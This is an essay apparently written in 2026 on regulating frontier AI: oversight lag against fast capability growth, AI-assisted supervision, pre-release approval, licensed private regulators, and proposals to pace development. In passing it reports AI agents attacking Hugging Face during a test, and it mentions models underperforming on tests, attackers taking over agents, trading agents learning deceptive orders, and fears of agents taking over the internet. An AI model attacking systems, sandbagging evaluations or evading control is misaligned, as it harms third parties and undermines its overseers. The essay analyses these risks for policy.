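The frontier may have too few actors for most of this to happen. Josh You calculates that Anthropic's yearly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of close to $40 billion in late 2026. Few companies can spend that much, and those that can depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print them. American bank regulators oversee thousands of banks, while an agency overseeing frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen to watch, each with a handful of major releases a year. A few hundred specialists could therefore follow them all.

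This answers the problems of overload and the least careful company well, as long as the frontier stays expensive. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that answer. The $40 billion also pays for serving customers and for failed experiments, so it is a poor guide to what a rival would need to copy the result. Many of the Claude models of 2026 also took less computing than legislators had expected of a frontier model. A small number of large companies can also be harder to discipline, as browser makers found when they withdrew trust from Symantec.

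Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without requiring entirely new ways of controlling them. They use the comparison to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is slow, because people and organizations have to adopt the products and change how they work. In slides about the paper, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes an AI code editor, which individuals then use to create simple apps. Benchmarks measure invention and are weak evidence of whether a product is useful.

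AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital that wants an AI system to choose treatments has to test it, train its staff, and satisfy its insurers and regulators, and any of them can say no. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in such uses lags decades behind what the technology can do. If they are right, medical device regulators don't face requests that double every few months, however fast the models improve. Existing institutions would have time to adapt, as they did with electricity, when factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

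Competition may also reward caution once a product reaches the public, whereas in the racing model cutting corners only ever helps a team to win. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, two years after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped developing robotaxis in 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously than either, kept operating. But people could see those crashes and knew whose cars were involved, which is often not true of harm from AI agents.

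A review in the legal journal Jotwell accepts the argument but says that it doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A reply titled *ai is not normal technology* accepts that the policy advice may be right but rejects the reasoning. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

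The events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor in several ways. Ordinary failures explain much of what went wrong. One of OpenAI's teams did not pass on a warning, and a contractor left a connection open. Long-established security practices address both mistakes. The companies blamed most of November's outages on the kinds of bugs and faulty updates that engineers have dealt with for decades. Models also still do much worse on work that a computer can't score than on work that it can.

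Slow adoption of AI protects people only from harm that comes through adoption, and the year's most serious AI incidents did not arise from adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a product for anyone to adopt. AI companies also adopt their own models fastest, because they need nobody's approval to use them in research. Even an organization that never adopts AI may have to respond at the pace AI sets. Once AI tools have found a flaw in PHP, everyone who uses PHP has to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

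## Speeding up oversight or slowing capability growth

How much AI capability grows before a remedy works depends on the oversight lag divided by the doubling time, so either shortening the lag or lengthening the doubling time would reduce that growth. With a 24-month lag and the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold. Halving the lag or doubling the doubling time would cut that to about 10-fold, and doing both would cut it to about 3-fold.

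If only oversight sped up, overseers would have to finish within 3.6 months to keep the horizon from more than doubling before they finished, and the FAA took longer than that to ground the 737 MAX. If overseers still needed 24 months, developers would have to stretch the doubling time to 24 months, and even the pace METR measured in early 2025 was more than three times as fast as that. An agency can speed up its own work, but slowing growth at the frontier requires every leading developer to take part.

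### Supervisors that use AI

Financial regulators already use AI, mostly to search more material than their staff could read. The European Central Bank uses a program to flag possible problems in the questionnaires banks submit about prospective managers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority scans about 100,000 new websites a day for signs of fraud.

Regulators have published few measured results. In 2017 Scott Bauguess, a senior economist at the SEC, reported that its algorithms were five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that could merit a referral to enforcement staff. If 2 in 100 filings merit a referral, then about 10 in 100 of the filings the algorithms flag would merit one, and staff would have to reject the other 90. That saves time, but it doesn't show that the SEC stopped any misconduct sooner.

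Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that supervisors can't keep relying on checks after the fact. Such checks assume that a firm's managers could foresee and control the risks. But a bank that gives an AI agent a goal doesn't choose the steps the agent takes, and it may not know about risks the model's developer built in. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 review of AI in retail finance, which warned that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Faster detection would not solve that problem, because a supervisor might learn within minutes that an agent had given customers bad advice and still not know whom to hold accountable. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover developers, a conclusion that does not favor Microsoft, which helped fund their work.

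Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, designed a system in which AI agents would do much of the supervising. Software beside each bank's model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and a second layer would enforce the bank's own policies. In a third layer, the regulator's agents would collect anonymized data from many banks and look for patterns that no single bank could see, such as several trading programs learning to manipulate prices together. Independent auditors would run a fourth layer. They worked through an example with trading agents that learn to place deceptive orders, but the design remains a proposal.

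Supervisors who relied on such a system would have to trust its vendors and the data that banks send. The system could fail if the supervisor's model had the same blind spots as the banks' models, or if someone attacked it. Kurshan and colleagues warn that attackers could take over AI agents, and they recommend using different agents under separate control.

AI also speeds up some parts of the lag more than others. In the earlier example of a 24-month lag, noticing and diagnosing the problem took four months. If AI cut that to one month, the time horizon would still grow 57-fold over the remaining 21-month lag, instead of 100-fold over 24 months.

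### Rules agreed in advance

Legislators can shorten the third part by deciding beforehand what will happen when a measurement crosses a limit. In the same example, removing the eight months spent deciding would cut the growth to about 22-fold.

US banking law has worked this way since 1991. As a bank's capital falls through a series of limits, regulators must impose tighter restrictions. If capital falls to 2% of assets, they generally have 90 days to take control of the bank. Congress wanted to stop regulators from repeatedly delaying action against failing banks. But Congress's audit office found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, because a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money,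 because most of the losses on its bonds were not counted under the rule.

AI developers have made similar promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI promised to stop development if a model reached a critical threshold without adequate safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the three companies of these promises in an August 2026 letter, argued that the time to keep them had come, and demanded a pause. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

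These promises have had some effect. After OpenAI applied its critical threshold to its Astra model, it locked the model down and took extra precautions. But it did not want an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release the model soon. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A few weeks later, the company adopted a short waiting period before new models may help with such research.

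In both cases the company measured its own model and chose the consequence. A company can also relax its own rules, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could fix the consequence in advance, but the public would still have to trust whoever measured the model. The trigger would fail if the test measured the wrong thing, as the capital rule did at Silicon Valley Bank, or if the model performed worse than it could.

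### Licensed private regulators

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed another way to speed up oversight in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. (He later co-founded Anthropic.) They called it a regulatory market, and it works like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators, which develop their own methods for achieving those outcomes.
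3. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government inspects the private regulators and withdraws the license of any that fail.

Private regulators could pay staff more than a government agency can and revise their methods without a new law. Competition would give them a reason to find cheaper and better tests. But companies may prefer the most lenient regulator, just as Gujarat's factories benefited from auditors who reported false readings. The public therefore has to trust the government to catch lenient regulators.

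Governments can judge private regulators by their results much more easily for car accidents than for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps each client's chance of a grave failure at 2% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 4%. If each has five clients, then after five years the strict regulator has a 60% chance of a perfect record, and the lax one still has a 36% chance. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods rather than their results, which requires the expertise it hoped to find in the private sector.

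Critics found a similar weakness in a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Gujarat's remedy of random assignment and a fixed fee from a central fund would remove much of that pressure, but also the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

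### Approval before release

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

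Amodei had favored laws that only required disclosure. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so binding rules might have missed them. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at finding security flaws. His earlier position matches Collingridge's advice to keep early decisions easy to correct, and he now judges that the early period is over.

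Approval requirements have prevented disasters in other fields. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Approval can also be slow. Amodei himself complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system. If frontier models come out about every six months, even a two-month review would take up a third of a model's time at the frontier.

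Under this system, the public has to trust the testers' methods and the officials who act on the results. AI auditors have no agreed standard yet, whereas aircraft inspectors apply standards that engineers refined over decades of accidents. Even with those standards, the FAA approved the 737 MAX without knowing enough about its flight-control software. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals would address this last problem by letting the government block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release.

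Anthropic's leaked draft gave the government much less power than that, letting it block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have qualified. Stanciuc reports that critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let officials block a model more easily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

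The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea of mandatory outside reviews in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

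### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

All four methods let capability grow as fast as developers can manage, except when someone blocks a particular model. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), because they feared that these methods might not be enough. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks the US government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling how fast the whole frontier advances.

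The signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman. Schulman added that companies should start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Others were more worried. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he called his numbers very approximate and said they change from day to day. The letter therefore shows wide agreement on creating the ability to slow down, but not on when to use it.

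### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that more capable agents behaving just as badly could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

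He also explained why he had thought a pause pointless in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In his view, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make models safer.

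His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance.

In November Amodei turned this into five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier. The first three are risk assessments whenever a company starts training or using a new frontier model, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow growth directly:

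- A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or use of a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

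A fixed waiting period slows development proportionally more as development speeds up. Suppose a company takes six months to build each model and can't start the next until the waiting period ends and it can use the last model to help. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait adds about 50%. If AI shortened the work to one month, the 14-day wait would add about 50% and the 90-day wait about 300%. In practice, the company can keep working with its older models while it waits, so the slowdown would be smaller.

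### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested stronger limits in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options after most of a week's work and called them tentative:

1. The government orders a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Companies could, for example, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
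2. Companies must spend a minimum share of their computing on customers, perhaps 70%, and another minimum on safety research, perhaps 25%.
3. Companies may use AI for research into AI only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest measure and choosing either the second or the third. They think the fourth would be best if officials carried it out well, because a company could then advance quickly whenever it showed that doing so was safe. But they consider it vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials, because risk estimates are subjective.

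The third option is far stricter than Amodei's waiting period. At the current doubling time, the best model's time horizon would be nearly six times that of a model nine months older, but less than twice that of a model 90 days older. The fourth depends heavily on where the government sets the limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Over a year, that adds up to about 11% for a single company, which few voters would accept if they were told the annual figure.

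### Measuring and verifying a limit

Overseers can limit what goes into AI development, what comes out, or how companies use their models. Computing, one of the inputs, is the easiest to count because auditors can compare a company's records with its chips and electricity use. But auditors can't tell from the amount of computing how much the company has learned to do with it. Suppose a company spent 40% of its computing on improving its models, and the second option cut that to 5%. If its total computing quadruples every year, after 18 months the 5% will be as much computing as the original 40%, even without better methods. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capability too, and to adjust the minimum shares.

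One suggestion is to use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests. Some of the tests should be private, so that companies can't train their models to pass them. Testers would also need access to unreleased models. They would have to keep writing harder tests as models improved, as METR found when its tasks became too easy.

Limits on how companies use a model may be the hardest to verify. Anthropic's waiting period still allows a new model to work on safety and security. An engineer could ask it for a better way to detect cheating in training, then use the answer to make the next model more capable as well. An auditor would have to read the model's work and judge its purpose. To address this problem for computing set aside for safety, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that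 secretly used that computing to work on capabilities would then be giving its methods to rivals.

All these limits require someone inside the company to check its records. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Even embedded evaluators could miss work at a data center nobody had told them about, which is one reason to count chips independently.

### What companies and governments have done

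By early December 2026, individual companies had slowed down a little, and no law required it:

| Measure | Proposed | Done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days by law, or perhaps nine months | 14 days, at Anthropic |
| Slower training | Limits across the industry | At least six weeks' delay to Anthropic's next model; two-week halt to OpenAI's Astra |
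| Power to block release, training and internal use | New federal law | Bills in Congress |
| Minimum computing for safety research | 25% | No rule |
| Coordination with China | Agreements on AI safety | Steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents |

According to Constantin, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The EU's delay to its rules for hiring, credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk uses was much longer, at 16 months. Anthropic describes its steps as experiments and could end them at any time.

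### Objections to slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown worry that China would catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A delay of a few weeks would use up little of that lead, but a nine-month delay could use up most of it. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying access to data centers abroad, and protecting American models from theft. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by training on their outputs or stealing their methods, so slower American progress would itself slow China. That is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but less so as they catch up. The case for longer delays depends heavily on how much of China's progress relies on American models, which nobody has measured.

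Slowing down would also delay benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, but he argues that progress would still seem fast and that the delay would make it safer. Some limits could give the public more AI in the short run. For example, a company required to spend 70% of its computing on customers could serve more of them, though its models would improve more slowly. In medicine, Amodei thinks regulators could save time by accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. If that got a drug to patients a year sooner, it would more than make up for a six-week delay to a model.

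The fear that pacing would concentrate power has some basis. Mowshowitz concedes that any mechanism for slowing development puts some group in charge of it. An administration could use the power to block models against a company it disliked, and the Defense Department has already tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process. Requiring a court order, as Anthropic's draft did, protects companies better but also makes a dangerous model harder to stop. A fixed waiting period gives officials less room for favoritism than a judgment about risk does. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond replies that uncontrolled acceleration could also concentrate power by putting one company far ahead of everyone else.

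Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies to develop models more slowly could look like that. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would also avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not be making an agreement with each other. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has.

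Critics have long accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. His proposals would spare small startups because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but an industry-wide limit could also make it harder for others to overtake the leaders. Anthropic's draft would also have exempted it from some state laws, although Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay and the waiting period, so investors apparently did not expect these steps to cost the company much. The rise doesn't settle whether he is sincere, but it suggests judging each rule by whether it would restrain Anthropic too.

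The White House prefers voluntary action. Basu reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the September Accord, and vowed not to "stifle" AI. Amodei signed the Accord but argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that they will try to regulate AI but the administration will veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

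### The complaint that these steps are too weak

Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. In August the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He argued that if the work is dangerous enough, a company gains by stopping even if its rivals continue, and its example makes it easier for them to stop too. He therefore rejected the usual argument that a company would lose too much by stopping alone. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team that takes more precautions becomes less likely to win. Irving's argument is stronger if stopping changes what rivals do, an effect that model leaves out.

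Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for systems much more capable than people, and calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He supports stronger federal rules that leave states free to go further, but in August he did not yet think a full pause was warranted.

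Part of this dispute is about how developers would use the extra time. In August, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of more than 1,000 researchers at OpenAI were working on keeping AI under control once it automates AI research. If that was right, a six-week delay at OpenAI would have added about 120 researcher-weeks of such work. Moving another 100 researchers to the problem would have added almost as much in about eight days.
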